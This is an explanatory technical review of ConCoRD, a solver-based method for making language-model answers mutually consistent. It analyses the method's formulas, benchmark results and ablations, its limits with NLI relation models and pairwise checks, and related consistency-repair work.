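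To prevent this, Mitchell and colleagues try a different factor, called entailment correction, which is meant to favour combinations that accept both the premise and the consequence over those that satisfy the entailment by rejecting the premise. But the formula in the paper gives the lowest value, 1 − r, when both statements are false, and the middle value, √(1 − r), when the premise is true and the consequence false. Breaking the entailment would then score higher than rejecting both statements, when it should score lower.

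The PDF and the web version print the same condition, so the likely explanation is a misprint in the original text. The paper's explanation makes sense if the lowest value is for a true premise with a false consequence:

| Premise | Consequence | Ordinary factor | Corrected factor | Corrected, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True | False | 1 − r | 1 − r | 0.1 |
| False | True or false | 1 | √(1 − r) | 0.32 |

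On this reading, the corrected factor is the ordinary one, multiplied by √(1 − r) if the premise is false. This affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying the premise's odds by 1/√(1 − r), so the correction favors answer sets that treat the premise as true. When r is 0.9, each entailment multiplies those odds by 3.16. In MaxSAT terms, each entailment adds a soft clause for its premise, with half the weight of the entailment clause.

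The premise gets this bonus whether the consequence is true or false. If the consequence is true, the entailment favours the premise by a factor of 3.16. If it is false, the penalty of 0.1 outweighs the bonus, and the entailment counts against the premise by the same factor. Leaving aside the base model's probability and any other relations, a premise whose entailments all have equal confidence is now accepted if most of its consequences are true.

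In the penguin example, the correction lowers the score for "not a bird, and can't fly" from 19 to 6.0, below the 7.6 for a bird that can't fly. Adding the nine true consequences lowers the score for "not a bird" to about 0.0002.

The correction has a logical weakness, because a statement can be false even when its consequences are true. Suppose the base model is 95% sure that a poodle is not a cat. The relation model predicts that a cat is an animal, is a mammal, has fur and has a tail, each with a probability of 0.9, and the base model accepts all four for poodles. Without the correction, rejecting "a poodle is a cat" scores 19 and accepting it scores 1. With the correction, rejecting it scores 19 × 0.01 = 0.19, so ConCoRD would accept that a poodle is a cat.

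A contradiction can prevent this. Suppose the base model firmly accepts that a poodle is a dog, and the relation model gives 0.9 to the contradiction between being a dog and being a cat. Accepting the cat statement then scores only 0.1, so ConCoRD rejects it again. The correction is therefore safer when the relation model also finds contradictions between mutually exclusive categories. Mitchell and colleagues treat the correction as an optional setting, and tuning turned it on for six of their seven base models.

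### A simpler rule for resolving conflicts

A much simpler system could change the answer with lower confidence in each contradictory pair. In the Kabul example, this gives the same result as the solver. The base model assigns Tbilisi 55% confidence for Afghanistan and 90% for Georgia, so the simpler system changes the answer for Afghanistan.

The two methods differ when one answer conflicts with several others. Suppose a base model accepts that a whale is a fish (80% sure), that it is a mammal (75%) and that it feeds its young with milk (75%). The relation model finds that the first answer contradicts each of the other two, with a probability of 0.9. The simple rule compares one pair at a time and rejects both correct answers, because the base model is slightly less sure of each than of the wrong one. With both exponents set to 1, this choice scores 4, while rejecting only "a whale is a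 fish" scores 3 × 3 = 9, so ConCoRD would keep the two correct answers. It would also keep two wrong answers and reject a correct one that the base model was slightly more sure of.

*LIQMA*, another student project that Mitchell mentored, by Liu, Yang and Ng, tested this simple rule on batches of ten statements. The rule flipped far more answers than any other method it tried and scored very badly on every measure. A gentler rule worked better. It averaged how strongly each statement contradicted the others, giving more weight to the confident ones, and flipped the statement only if that average was high enough compared with the base model's confidence in it. This rule was more accurate than a MaxSAT solver, although the solver left fewer contradictions.

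That comparison may understate how well the solver can perform. Liu and colleagues describe giving a contradiction with a probability of 0.9 a weight of only 0.1, so the strongest contradictions would have had the least influence on the solver's choice.

Agarwal and colleagues made a more useful comparison. Their greedy method gave every statement a score based on the base model's confidence and the other statements in the batch. It flipped the statement with the lowest score, recalculated all the scores, and repeated this until no score was below a threshold or it reached a maximum number of flips. They tested it on 8,500 yes/no answers from Macaw, of which 1,513 were wrong:

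| Method | F1 | Consistency | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 0.787 | 0.826 | – | – |
| Greedy, best version | 0.833 | 0.858 | 446 | 39 |
| MaxSAT solver | 0.829 | 0.896 | 721 | 304 |

The solver corrected 275 more answers than the greedy method but spoiled 265 more, so the two ended up with almost the same number of errors. The solver's answers were more consistent with each other, which is what it optimises for. Agarwal and colleagues describe the solver results as preliminary, and they used probabilities rather than logarithms as weights, so ConCoRD's solver might compare differently. The greedy method looks better for a user who wants to avoid spoiling correct answers, since 92% of its flips were corrections, compared with 70% for the solver.

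Speed is another possible reason to prefer a greedy method. Li, Wang and Mudel's *MemoryBank*, a third project that Mitchell mentored, stored every earlier answer and compared each new one with a few related ones. If more of these contradicted the new answer than supported it, the system used the base model's confidence to decide which answers to flip. They report that this was much faster than MaxSAT, which had to handle more clauses as the store grew. ConCoRD avoids that growth by solving each batch separately, and it takes only a few milliseconds per question, so it would gain little from a faster method.

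## How much did it improve answers in the original experiments?

In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on three tasks with seven base models. It raised the main score of every model, by between 0.014 and 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task and measure | Base model | Alone | With ConCoRD | Best possible | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (F1) | Macaw-Large | 0.831 | 0.914 | 1 | 49% |
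| | Macaw-3B | 0.855 | 0.931 | 1 | 52% |
| Questions about pictures (accuracy) | LXMERT | 0.656 | 0.706 | 0.824 | 30% |
| | ViLT | 0.784 | 0.804 | 0.882 | 20% |
| Natural Questions (word-overlap F1) | T5-Small | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.281 | 24% |
| | T5-Large | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.393 | 18% |
| | T5-3B | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.423 | 21% |

"Best possible" is the score for always choosing the best of the base model's candidate answers. It is 1 for yes/no questions, because one of the two options is always right. The last column shows ConCoRD's gain as a share of the gap between the base model's score and the best possible score. For LXMERT, that is 0.050 divided by 0.168, or 30%.

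A better base model often helped more than ConCoRD did. Replacing LXMERT with ViLT raised accuracy by 0.128, while adding ConCoRD to LXMERT raised it by 0.050. On Natural Questions, T5-Large beat T5-Small by 0.107, while ConCoRD improved T5-Small by only 0.018. On yes/no questions, however, ConCoRD helped more than a larger model did. Macaw-Large is about a quarter the size of Macaw-3B, but it scored 0.914 with ConCoRD, compared with 0.855 for Macaw-3B alone.

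### Yes/no questions about animals and plants

The yes/no questions came from the BeliefBank dataset. Kassner and colleagues chose 121 general concepts, such as "mammal", and collected facts about them from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. They turned these facts into rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", and removed incorrect ones by hand. They also added rules that nothing can belong to two neighbouring categories, such as fish and birds. Applying the rules to 85 animals and plants produced more than 12,000 statements labelled true or false.

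Mitchell and colleagues turned 12,636 of these statements into questions such as "Is it true that a lion is able to drink liquids?" ConCoRD raised Macaw-Large's consistency score from 0.835 to 0.920 and Macaw-3B's from 0.871 to 0.947. Both models' answers also became more accurate.

Macaw's mistakes on this task were probably easy for a coherence check to find. In the tests by Kassner and colleagues, Macaw-Large answered Yes to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its Yes answers were right. For example, it answered Yes to the statement that a poodle is a bathroom, which conflicts with many correct answers, such as that a poodle is a dog, an animal and a living thing.

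The same base model, Macaw-Large, had an F1 of 0.693 on its own in the tests by Kassner and colleagues and 0.831 in those by Mitchell and colleagues, on almost the same statements. The likely cause is that the two teams worded the questions or presented the answer options differently. The 0.138 difference in F1 is larger than ConCoRD's gain of 0.083, so changing the prompt may matter as much as adding a coherence check.

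### The comparison with hand-collected rules

Mitchell and colleagues also ran the solver with the BeliefBank rules in place of the relation model's predictions:

| Relations used | Macaw-Large F1 | Macaw-Large consistency | Macaw-3B F1 | Macaw-3B consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.831 | 0.835 | 0.855 | 0.871 |
| Hand-collected rules | 0.862 | 0.934 | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| Relation model (ConCoRD) | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.947 |

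Macaw-Large had a higher consistency score with the hand-collected rules than with the relation model, but a lower F1. Macaw-3B did better on both measures with the relation model. The hand-collected rules should have an advantage in this comparison, especially in consistency, because the consistency score counts violations of those same rules.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting relations and filtering out the doubtful ones may work better here than rigidly applying fixed rules. This would make sense if the rules had exceptions. For example, a rule that birds can fly would push the solver towards a wrong answer about penguins. A relation model might give that entailment a low probability, and the threshold λ would then remove it.

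But this explanation is unlikely because of how Kassner and colleagues labelled the statements. For each animal or plant, they labelled by hand only the statements that no other statement implied, then used the rules to work out the remaining labels. If the rules included "birds can fly", the answer key would list "penguins can fly" as true, and a solver that followed the rule would be marked correct. Exceptions to the rules therefore shouldn't have lowered the F1 of the hand-collected rules.

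A second possibility is that the rule set included unreliable reversed rules. Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules that run backwards, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog, or a cat, or …". In their own system, several of these weak rules together changed the correct answer "a rat is not a cat" to "a rat is a cat".

Mitchell and colleagues appear to have had the reversed rules too, judging by the number of rules in each paper. Kassner and colleagues count 1,836 forward rules and 388 pairs of categories that exclude each other. Counting each pair as two rules gives their total of 2,612. Mitchell and colleagues report 4,060 rules, which equals 2 × 1,836 + 388, the total if each forward rule also had a reversed version and each pair counted once.

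If the solver treated each reversed rule as an ordinary entailment, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog", the rules would have pushed it towards false answers. This could also explain why using the rules gave Macaw-3B less consistent answers than using the relation model. The consistency score probably excluded the reversed rules, since even a perfect set of answers would violate many of them. Mitchell and colleagues don't describe how they handled reversed rules, so this is a guess.

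The relation model may also have found useful relations that the rules lacked. It compares every pair of statements about an animal, while the rules link only some pairs directly. Liu and colleagues expanded the 2,612 rules to 15,277 by chaining them, which shows how many links a rule list can leave implicit. A solver can follow such chains, but each rule in a chain is only a weighted preference, so a direct link can have more effect than a chain.

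The settings may also have affected the comparison. Mitchell and colleagues report tuned settings for ConCoRD but none for the hand-collected rules. Without entailment correction, an optional adjustment that favours accepting a premise, ConCoRD's F1 for Macaw-3B fell sharply to 0.886, below the rules' 0.905. If the rules ran without this correction, the comparison for Macaw-3B wasn't fair. For Macaw-Large, ConCoRD scored 0.909 without the correction, still well above the rules' 0.862.

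Poor tuning probably doesn't fully explain the result for Macaw-Large. Kassner and colleagues tuned the weights of their rules and reached an F1 of 0.858 with the same base model, just below Mitchell and colleagues' 0.862. But Kassner and colleagues started from a much lower score, so the results aren't fully comparable. The relation model's advantage over this rule set looks real for Macaw-Large, but it isn't good evidence that estimated relations are generally better than carefully chosen rules.

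### Questions about pictures

The second dataset, ConVQA, contains groups of related questions about the same picture. Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, built most of it automatically from pictures already labeled with objects and their properties. If a picture contained a white cup, their software generated "Is the cup white?", "Is the cup black?" and "What color is cup?", along with the correct answers. For a smaller test set, three people checked each question and removed incorrect or unnatural ones.

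This checked test set had 12,325 questions about 725 pictures. Mitchell and colleagues also used 725 pictures but report 6,751 questions, without explaining the difference. ConCoRD raised LXMERT's accuracy on these questions by 5.0 percentage points and ViLT's by 2.0.

Mitchell and colleagues also report "perfect consistency", the share of question groups in which the model answered every question correctly. It rose from 0.360 to 0.409 for LXMERT and from 0.489 to 0.548 for ViLT, but it measures accuracy by group. If a model looking at a picture of a brown horse answers "black" to "What color is the horse?" and "no" to "Is the horse brown?", its answers are consistent, but the group fails because both are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the score as a rough stand-in for consistency, but it can't show how many contradictions ConCoRD removed.

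Retraining improved accuracy much more than ConCoRD did on similar questions. Ray and colleagues trained an older picture model further on questions about roughly 10,000 ConVQA pictures and a smaller set of human-written questions. Its accuracy rose from 70.3% to 83.2%, and its perfect consistency from 36.3% to 54.7%. The comparison with ConCoRD is rough because the base model and the exact test questions were different. Mitchell and colleagues used labelled questions about 10,000 pictures just to tune ConCoRD's settings, and anyone with that much labelled data and enough computing power could have retrained the model instead.

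ConVQA also has a harder part, with questions that people wrote to require common sense. One pair asks whether a pizza is vegetarian and whether it has pepperoni on it. The retraining that worked so well on the automatically generated questions slightly lowered perfect consistency on these, from 26.1% to 24.7%. Mitchell and colleagues appear to have tested ConCoRD only on the automatically generated part, since their checked set of 725 pictures comes from it. Their results therefore don't show whether ConCoRD would help with the harder questions.

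### Natural Questions with an added sentence

In the third experiment, Mitchell and colleagues paired each of 2,713 test questions from Natural Questions with a context sentence. Only the relation model received the context, while the base model answered from memory.

The F1 in this experiment measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one. For example, the expected answer to a question about who founded the Ubuntu project is "Mark Richard Shuttleworth". The candidate answer "Mark Shuttleworth" contains no wrong words but only two of the three expected ones, so its F1 is 0.8.

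ConCoRD raised the average F1 by 0.014 to 0.019, a small gain for a system that had a relevant sentence from the right document. The gain was small partly because the base models often failed to propose a good answer. Even a perfect choice among T5-3B's four candidates would have scored only 0.423. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the questions and sentences were harder for the relation model than those in the other tasks.

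The experiment didn't test the obvious alternative of giving the sentence to the base model and asking the question again. A model given the sentence isn't limited to the four candidates it generated before. The results show that ConCoRD can use outside information, but not that ConCoRD is a good way to use it.

This experiment also says little about coherence between answers. ConCoRD handled each question separately and compared its candidates only with the added sentence.

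### How often a flip helped

For one base model in each task, Mitchell and colleagues counted the flips that improved the score and those that lowered it:

| Task | Base model | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Share helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Macaw-3B | 723 | 277 | 72% |
| Questions about pictures | LXMERT | 576 | 238 | 71% |
| Natural Questions | T5-3B | 168 | 69 | 71% |

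A flip from one wrong answer to an equally wrong one counts as neither helpful nor harmful. Helpful flips outnumbered harmful ones by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, even on Natural Questions. But more than a quarter of the flips in the table made an answer worse.

For yes/no questions, the net gain of 446 correct answers is only 3.5% of the 12,636 questions. F1 rose by more, from 0.855 to 0.931, because the metric doesn't count the many statements that Macaw correctly rejected. If the number of correct Yes answers stayed about the same, the flip counts and F1 scores imply that Macaw-3B made roughly 790 errors alone and 350 with ConCoRD, which would raise its accuracy from about 94% to 97%.

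On these estimates, ConCoRD corrected about nine in ten of Macaw-3B's errors but introduced 277 new ones, which would be most of the 350 errors that remained. To do better on this task, a system would mainly need to avoid changing correct answers to wrong ones, since few of the original errors were left to correct.

Some harmful flips in the picture task happened because the base model assigned high confidence to a wrong answer. In one example, ConCoRD changed a correct answer to fit the wrong one. Other flips counted as harmful only because the scoring was strict. In one case, ConCoRD lost credit for "sky" because the expected answer was "in sky".

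### Which parts of the system mattered

Mitchell and colleagues ran ConCoRD again with only contradictions and then with only entailments, tuning the settings separately each time:

| Base model | Alone | Both relations | Contradictions only | Entailments only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.827 |
| Macaw-3B | 0.855 | 0.931 | 0.865 | 0.917 |
| LXMERT | 0.656 | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.700 |
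| ViLT | 0.784 | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.800 |
| T5-Small | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| T5-Large | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.330 |
| T5-3B | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

The two Macaw models benefited from different types of relation. For Macaw-Large, contradictions alone provided about three quarters of the gain, while entailments alone made its answers slightly worse than no check. For Macaw-3B, entailments alone provided about four fifths of the gain, and contradictions added little. The questions were the same for both models, so it is hard to predict which relations a new base model would need, and using both is safer.

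On Natural Questions, using either kind of relation alone worked about as well as using both. This makes sense because a sentence that supports one candidate answer usually conflicts with the others, so the two kinds of relation often favour the same answer.

The choice of relation model also mattered. Mitchell and colleagues compared ALBERT with two versions of RoBERTa. One version was trained on MNLI, a general NLI dataset. The other, like ALBERT, was trained on data that included ANLI, a dataset of examples people wrote to fool existing models.

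| Relation model | Yes/no questions (Macaw-3B) | Pictures (LXMERT) | Natural Questions (T5-3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.855 | 0.656 | 0.332 |
| ALBERT, ANLI | 0.892 | 0.689 | 0.351 |
| RoBERTa, ANLI | 0.931 | 0.706 | 0.344 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.918 | 0.706 | 0.346 |

All three relation models improved on the base model in every task, but the worst model's gain was between a third and a half smaller than the best model's. ALBERT was the best on Natural Questions and the worst on the other two tasks. Mitchell and colleagues say that the reasons a particular NLI model suits a task "are not obvious", so a new user would have to try several.

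Entailment correction helped in five of the six tested combinations of base model and relation model. It had its largest effect on Macaw-3B, where it raised F1 from 0.886 to 0.931, more than half of ConCoRD's total gain. In the other four cases where it helped, it added between 0.005 and 0.013.

The exception was ViLT with the MNLI version of RoBERTa, where the correction lowered accuracy from 0.810 to 0.804. With the ANLI version, the correction raised ViLT's accuracy from 0.807 to 0.814. Mitchell and colleagues reported 0.804 as their main result for ViLT because MNLI with the correction had scored best on the validation questions. Choosing the settings that worked best on the test questions would have given a higher figure, so 0.804 is somewhat conservative.

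### What the tuned settings suggest

The trade-off weight β needs more careful tuning than the threshold λ. In tests with ViLT, some values of β gave poor results whatever the value of λ. The best β varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Tuned β |
|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 0.75 (Macaw-Large), 0.80 (Macaw-3B) |
| Questions about pictures | 0.21 (LXMERT), 0.40 (ViLT) |
| Natural Questions | 0.11 (T5-Small), 0.08 (T5-Large), 0.07 (T5-3B) |

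A higher β gives more influence to the base model. The value likely differed between the experiments partly because some base models were right more often than others. Macaw answered most of the yes/no questions correctly, so it made sense to give its answers a lot of weight. The T5 models were usually wrong on Natural Questions, and the relation model could compare their answers with a sentence from the right document.

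The number of relations per answer probably also matters. Each yes/no statement could conflict with any of about 148 others, and a high β stops many weak conflicts from overwhelming a confident answer. With Macaw-3B's β of 0.80, a 95% confident answer has a clause weight of 2.37 and a contradiction with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.45, so overturning the answer would take six such contradictions. On Natural Questions, each candidate can agree or conflict only with the added sentence. With T5-3B's β of 0.07, the same contradiction weighs about ten times as much as a 95% confident answer.

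In the yes/no and picture tasks, the more accurate base model had the higher β, as one would expect. On Natural Questions the order was reversed, though the differences were small. The tuned values therefore don't give a general rule for setting β from a base model's accuracy.

### How far the results carry over

All of these gains come from models with at most about 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that ConCoRD may help much larger models too, because Macaw-3B kept most of its lead over Macaw-Large when both used ConCoRD. But two sizes of one model are weak evidence for this, and ViLT, the better of the two picture models, gained less than LXMERT.

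The first two datasets suited the method because their questions were deliberately related. The yes/no task had about 149 questions per animal or plant, and each group of picture questions was about the same visible fact. People rarely ask a model so many overlapping questions. With fewer related answers, ConCoRD would have less evidence for finding and correcting mistakes.

The converter's training on BeliefBank facts may also have improved the yes/no results, but Mitchell and colleagues didn't test how much this overlap mattered.

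One other team has published results for ConCoRD on the yes/no task. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) report that ConCoRD raised Macaw-Large's F1 from 0.81 to 0.91 and its consistency score from 0.83 to 0.91. These figures are close to the original ones, but they come from the same base model, dataset and type of relation model, so they don't show how well ConCoRD works with other models or datasets.

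Their own method retrained Macaw-Large to give less probability to answers that break the BeliefBank rules. The retrained model reached an F1 of 0.96 and a consistency score of 0.99 on animals and plants not seen in training. Its labelled training facts came from the same set of 1,072 that Mitchell and colleagues used for tuning, but it was also trained on the rules behind the answer key and the consistency score, which ConCoRD never used. The comparison therefore favours retraining.

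There seems to be no published test of ConCoRD with a newer base model. The closest evidence is *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), which tested models on simple relations among 11 to 51 objects. Even strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini were not completely consistent, though they did better than smaller models. Two repair methods, different from ConCoRD's, could recover the correct answers when errors were sparse. This fits ConCoRD's own results, where it closed the largest share of the gap on yes/no questions, which the base model already mostly answered correctly.

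## What happens when the relation model is wrong or looks only at pairs?

A relation model can report a relation that doesn't hold, or miss one that does. A false relation can make the solver change a correct answer to a wrong one. For example, Bolivia's constitutional capital is Sucre, but its government sits in La Paz. Suppose, with invented figures, that the base model gives Sucre 0.6 and La Paz 0.4 when asked for the constitutional capital, and La Paz 0.9 and Sucre 0.1 when asked for the seat of government. The relation model then wrongly gives a probability of 0.9 that the two correct answers contradict each other. With both exponents set to 1, keeping the correct answers scores 1.5 × 9 × 0.1 = 1.35, while answering La Paz to both questions scores 0.67 × 9 = 6, so ConCoRD would change the first answer from Sucre to La Paz.

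When the relation model misses a relation, the base model's answers often stay the same. For example, if it had missed the contradiction between the two Tbilisi answers, ConCoRD would have kept the base model's wrong answer for Afghanistan.

But a missed relation can also make the answers worse than they would be with no check, if the relation model finds other relations among the same answers. In the whale example, the base model is 80% sure of "fish" and 75% sure of both "mammal" and "milk". ConCoRD correctly rejects "fish" if the relation model finds both contradictions. If the relation model misses the one between "fish" and "milk", rejecting "fish" still scores 3 × 3 = 9, but rejecting "mammal" now scores 4 × 3 = 12. ConCoRD would then keep the wrong answer and reject a correct one.

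Raising the confidence threshold λ removes some false relations but makes the system miss more true ones. A better NLI model could reduce both errors, and ConCoRD's gains depended on which NLI model it used.

### How reliable are NLI models?

Developers rarely test large language models on NLI any more, so recent accuracy figures are hard to find. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2025) ran six models of different sizes on five NLI benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks can still distinguish better models from worse ones.

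*Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels* (Wu and Last, 2025) tests four small NLI models of the kind ConCoRD uses, including a version of RoBERTa, all trained on MNLI. The models labelled 88% to 91% of the MNLI pairs correctly, but only 62% to 67% of pairs from another dataset, WANLI. On the third round of ANLI, a deliberately difficult dataset, their accuracy was between 21% and 41%. Random guessing among three labels would get about 33%. Ordinary answers are probably much easier than ANLI, but the drop shows that 90% accuracy on familiar data doesn't carry over to unfamiliar sentences.

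Wu and Last mainly wanted to know whether each model's labels were consistent with each other. They took a premise and a hypothesis from a dataset and made a third sentence by replacing one word of the hypothesis with its antonym. The model labelled the original and changed hypotheses in both orders, and Wu and Last kept only the cases where both labels were entailment or both were contradiction. They then checked whether the model's label for the premise and the changed hypothesis followed from its other labels. This check needs no human labels because it only compares the model's labels with each other.

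The table gives the share of cases in which the four models broke each rule on MNLI:

| Premise and hypothesis | Hypothesis and changed hypothesis | Premise and changed hypothesis should be | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Entailment | 6% to 10% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | Contradiction | 26% to 35% |
| Neutral | Entailment | Not contradiction | 2% to 5% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | Not entailment | 1% to 2% |

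The second rule matters most for finding conflicts. Suppose a relation model predicts that "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog", and that "Rex is a dog" contradicts "Rex is a cat", but misses the contradiction between the poodle and cat statements and labels them neutral. ConCoRD's solver can make up for this if the batch includes the question about dogs, because accepting both "poodle" and "cat" would then break one of the other two relations. Without that question, the solver has no relation connecting the two answers.

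A broken rule doesn't show which label is wrong, and some of the violations may come from a false label earlier in the chain. For example, ModernBERT, one of the models, labelled "You can ride a roller coaster" and "You can walk a roller coaster" as entailing each other.

Some violations may not be mistakes, because entailment in the looser sense of "most likely true" doesn't always carry over from one step to the next. A penguin is a bird and a bird can most likely fly, but it doesn't follow that a penguin can. *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) describes the logical properties of NLI as poorly understood. A solver that chains NLI labels treats them as strict logic, which may be wrong even when each label is reasonable.

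### How one wrong answer spreads

Relations can spread a mistake even when they are all correct. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) analyses systems that use logical rules to reduce the number of questions they ask a language model. Such a system asks yes/no questions one at a time, accepts each answer, and skips any question whose answer already follows from the rules and earlier answers. It never revises an accepted answer. Gui and Shen assume that the rules are true and that each of the model's answers is independently wrong with the same small probability ε.

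Suppose the questions are whether a toy robot is a poodle, a dog, a mammal and an animal. The correct answer to each is No, but the language model would wrongly answer Yes to "poodle". If the system asks about poodles first, it accepts the Yes, infers that the robot is a dog, a mammal and an animal, and gets all four answers wrong. If it asks any of the other questions first, the correct No implies that the robot isn't a poodle, so the system never asks the poodle question.

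In a random order, "poodle" comes first a quarter of the time. The mistake therefore costs 4 × 1/4 = 1 wrong answer on average, the same as if the system had used no rules. Gui and Shen prove that this balance holds whenever each rule involves at most two statements, as entailments and contradictions between pairs do. With n questions, of which the rules alone settle b, the expected number of wrong final answers lies between

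ε(n − b) − ε²n(n − 1)

and

ε(n − b) + ½ε²n²(n − 1)

For ten questions, none settled by the rules, and an error rate of one in a thousand, this gives between 0.0099 and 0.0105 wrong answers on average. Asking all ten questions without any rules gives 0.01.

The bound is only useful when errors are very rare. Batches in ConCoRD's yes/no task average 149 questions. For a batch of that size and an error rate of 5%, the bound is over 4,000 wrong answers, far more than the number of questions. The result also depends on the order being random. A system that always started with the most specific category would get all four answers about the robot wrong every time.

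When rules have more than one premise, a mistake can lead to more wrong answers. Suppose a language model wrongly accepts that a whale is a fish. Combined with the true statements that fish have gills and that fish have scales, this implies two more false statements, that whales have gills and that whales have scales. Gui and Shen's formula gives an average of 1.6 wrong answers with two such rules and about 9 with a hundred. REFLEX, a later system that also checks a model's answers for conflicts, uses rules with several premises.

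The same problem affects software that decides which records describe the same thing. If A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C, so this rule connects three answers. When Gui and Shen compared citation records with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it got 6.6% of the pairs wrong. When the software compared pairs of records of the same paper in random order, each wrong answer led to 2.31 wrong final decisions on average. Comparing one record with all the others first reduced this to 1.23. With either order, the final decisions were logically consistent, so a consistency score would not have detected the errors.

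ConCoRD avoids some of this by choosing all its answers together. In the robot example, the consistent set closest to the language model's four answers is No to everything, because it changes only one answer. Gui and Shen show that with rules about pairs, a method that picks the closest consistent set completely removes a single wrong answer if accepting it would have changed at least three answers. ConCoRD's solver works similarly but also considers confidence.

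None of these results cover false relations. Given the false rule that all birds can fly, a system that accepted answers in order could go from the correct answer that a penguin is a bird to the wrong answer that a penguin can fly, and then to anything that follows from that.

### Averaging over uncertain relations

A system can reduce the harm from false relations by not committing to a single set of them. In *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, Feng and Bikakis (2026) compare committing to a single set with not doing so. They test this on enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. For example, "The forecast predicts rain, so take an umbrella" leaves out the premise that umbrellas are useful in the rain. Their system chooses which of two candidates better fills such a gap.

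The system breaks the sentences into small statements, then an NLI model predicts how the statements on one side of the argument relate to those on the other. The first method, Top-Link, keeps only the most confident entailment or contradiction for each statement it needs to support. The second, PWAL, considers every combination of these links, including leaving a statement unlinked, and averages the results. Both score each combination with the RC2 solver, and a lower score means a better fit.

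In one example, the statement to support is that an animal moves. One source statement entails it with a confidence of 0.88, and another contradicts it with a confidence of 0.83. If the argument asserts both source statements, Top-Link uses only the entailment and gives a score of −1, which means full support. If the 0.88 relation is false, Top-Link has ignored the evidence that could have revealed the error. Averaging gives equal weight to the entailment (−1), the contradiction (+1) and no link (0), for a score of 0.

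Feng and Bikakis tested both methods on five tasks. They also tried giving the complete texts to the NLI model and comparing its scores directly. The table shows accuracy in percent, counting a tie between the candidates as half a correct answer:

| Task | Top-Link | Averaging | NLI model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise (ARCT) | 52.48 | 54.34 | 70.05 |
| Missing premise (CDED) | 68.75 | 74.79 | 80.00 |
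| Missing conclusion (iDebate) | 63.25 | 63.70 | 72.50 |
| Missing conclusion (AAE2) | 54.86 | 55.86 | 70.57 |
| Best explanation of events (αNLI) | 50.13 | 50.63 | 57.75 |

Averaging did better than Top-Link on every task, but only the gain on CDED was statistically significant. If ties count as wrong, the gains look much bigger, up to 31 percentage points on ARCT, mostly because Top-Link tied on 65% of the ARCT examples and averaging broke nearly all of those ties. But averaging chose correctly in only about 52% of them, barely better than chance.

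The NLI model alone was the most accurate on every task. Breaking the sentences into pieces and linking them probably introduced more errors than the logic removed. This is a reason to compare whole statements, as ConCoRD does.

Averaging reduces the influence of a confident false relation, but it gives more influence to doubtful ones. In PWAL, every entailment or contradiction has the same chance of being included, regardless of the NLI model's confidence, which only affects the link's weight once it is included. Scoring with an average over 100 random combinations also took about 84 times as long as scoring with Top-Link, but still only around a tenth of a second per example.

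ConCoRD falls between the two methods. It would pass both the 0.88 entailment and the 0.83 contradiction to the solver, as long as they were above the threshold. But for each pair of statements it keeps only the most probable label. If the relation model gave a pair 0.50 for entailment and 0.45 for neutral, ConCoRD would either use the entailment or drop it, depending on λ. Averaging could help in such cases, but the enthymeme results suggest the gain would be small.

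### Conflicts that no pair contains

Even a perfect relation model can miss a conflict if it only compares pairs. Consider three answers about a train:

- It leaves from platform 1 or platform 2.
- It doesn't leave from platform 1.
- It doesn't leave from platform 2.

Suppose a base model answers that a train leaves from platform 1 or 2, that it doesn't leave from platform 1, and that it doesn't leave from platform 2. Any two of these answers can be true together, but all three can't. If the first two are true, the train leaves from platform 2; if the first and third are true, it leaves from platform 1; and if the last two are true, it leaves from some other platform. A relation model should label every pair neutral, so ConCoRD's solver would receive no relations and accept all three answers.

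A pairwise system could prevent this only by treating two of the statements as contradictory when they are not. The solver might then reject a consistent pair of answers.

The sparrow example from Mitchell and colleagues has the same structure. "A sparrow is a bird" contradicts "a sparrow doesn't have feet" only if birds have feet, and the NLI model has to supply that fact from its training. It can't supply facts that its training didn't include. If a company bars contractors from opening the archive, a relation model that compares only "Priya is a contractor" and "Priya can open the archive" has no basis for finding a contradiction.

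*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that for any N of at least 3, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. The proof uses N variables that can each take one of N − 1 values. For each pair of variables, the set includes a claim that their values differ.

For N = 4, an example is four people and only three rooms, with six claims that each put a different pair of people in separate rooms. All six claims together would require a fourth room, but any five can be true because the two people in the remaining claim can share a room. Checking pairs of claims, or any group smaller than the full set, therefore won't reveal the conflict.

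### Asking about whole sets of claims

QXR, a system by He and colleagues, uses a language model to check whether a whole set of claims can all be true. If the set fails, QXR looks for a minimal conflict, a group of claims that can't all be true but would be consistent if any one of them were removed. It then deletes claims to break the conflicts it has found, and repeats the process until the remaining set passes the language model's check.

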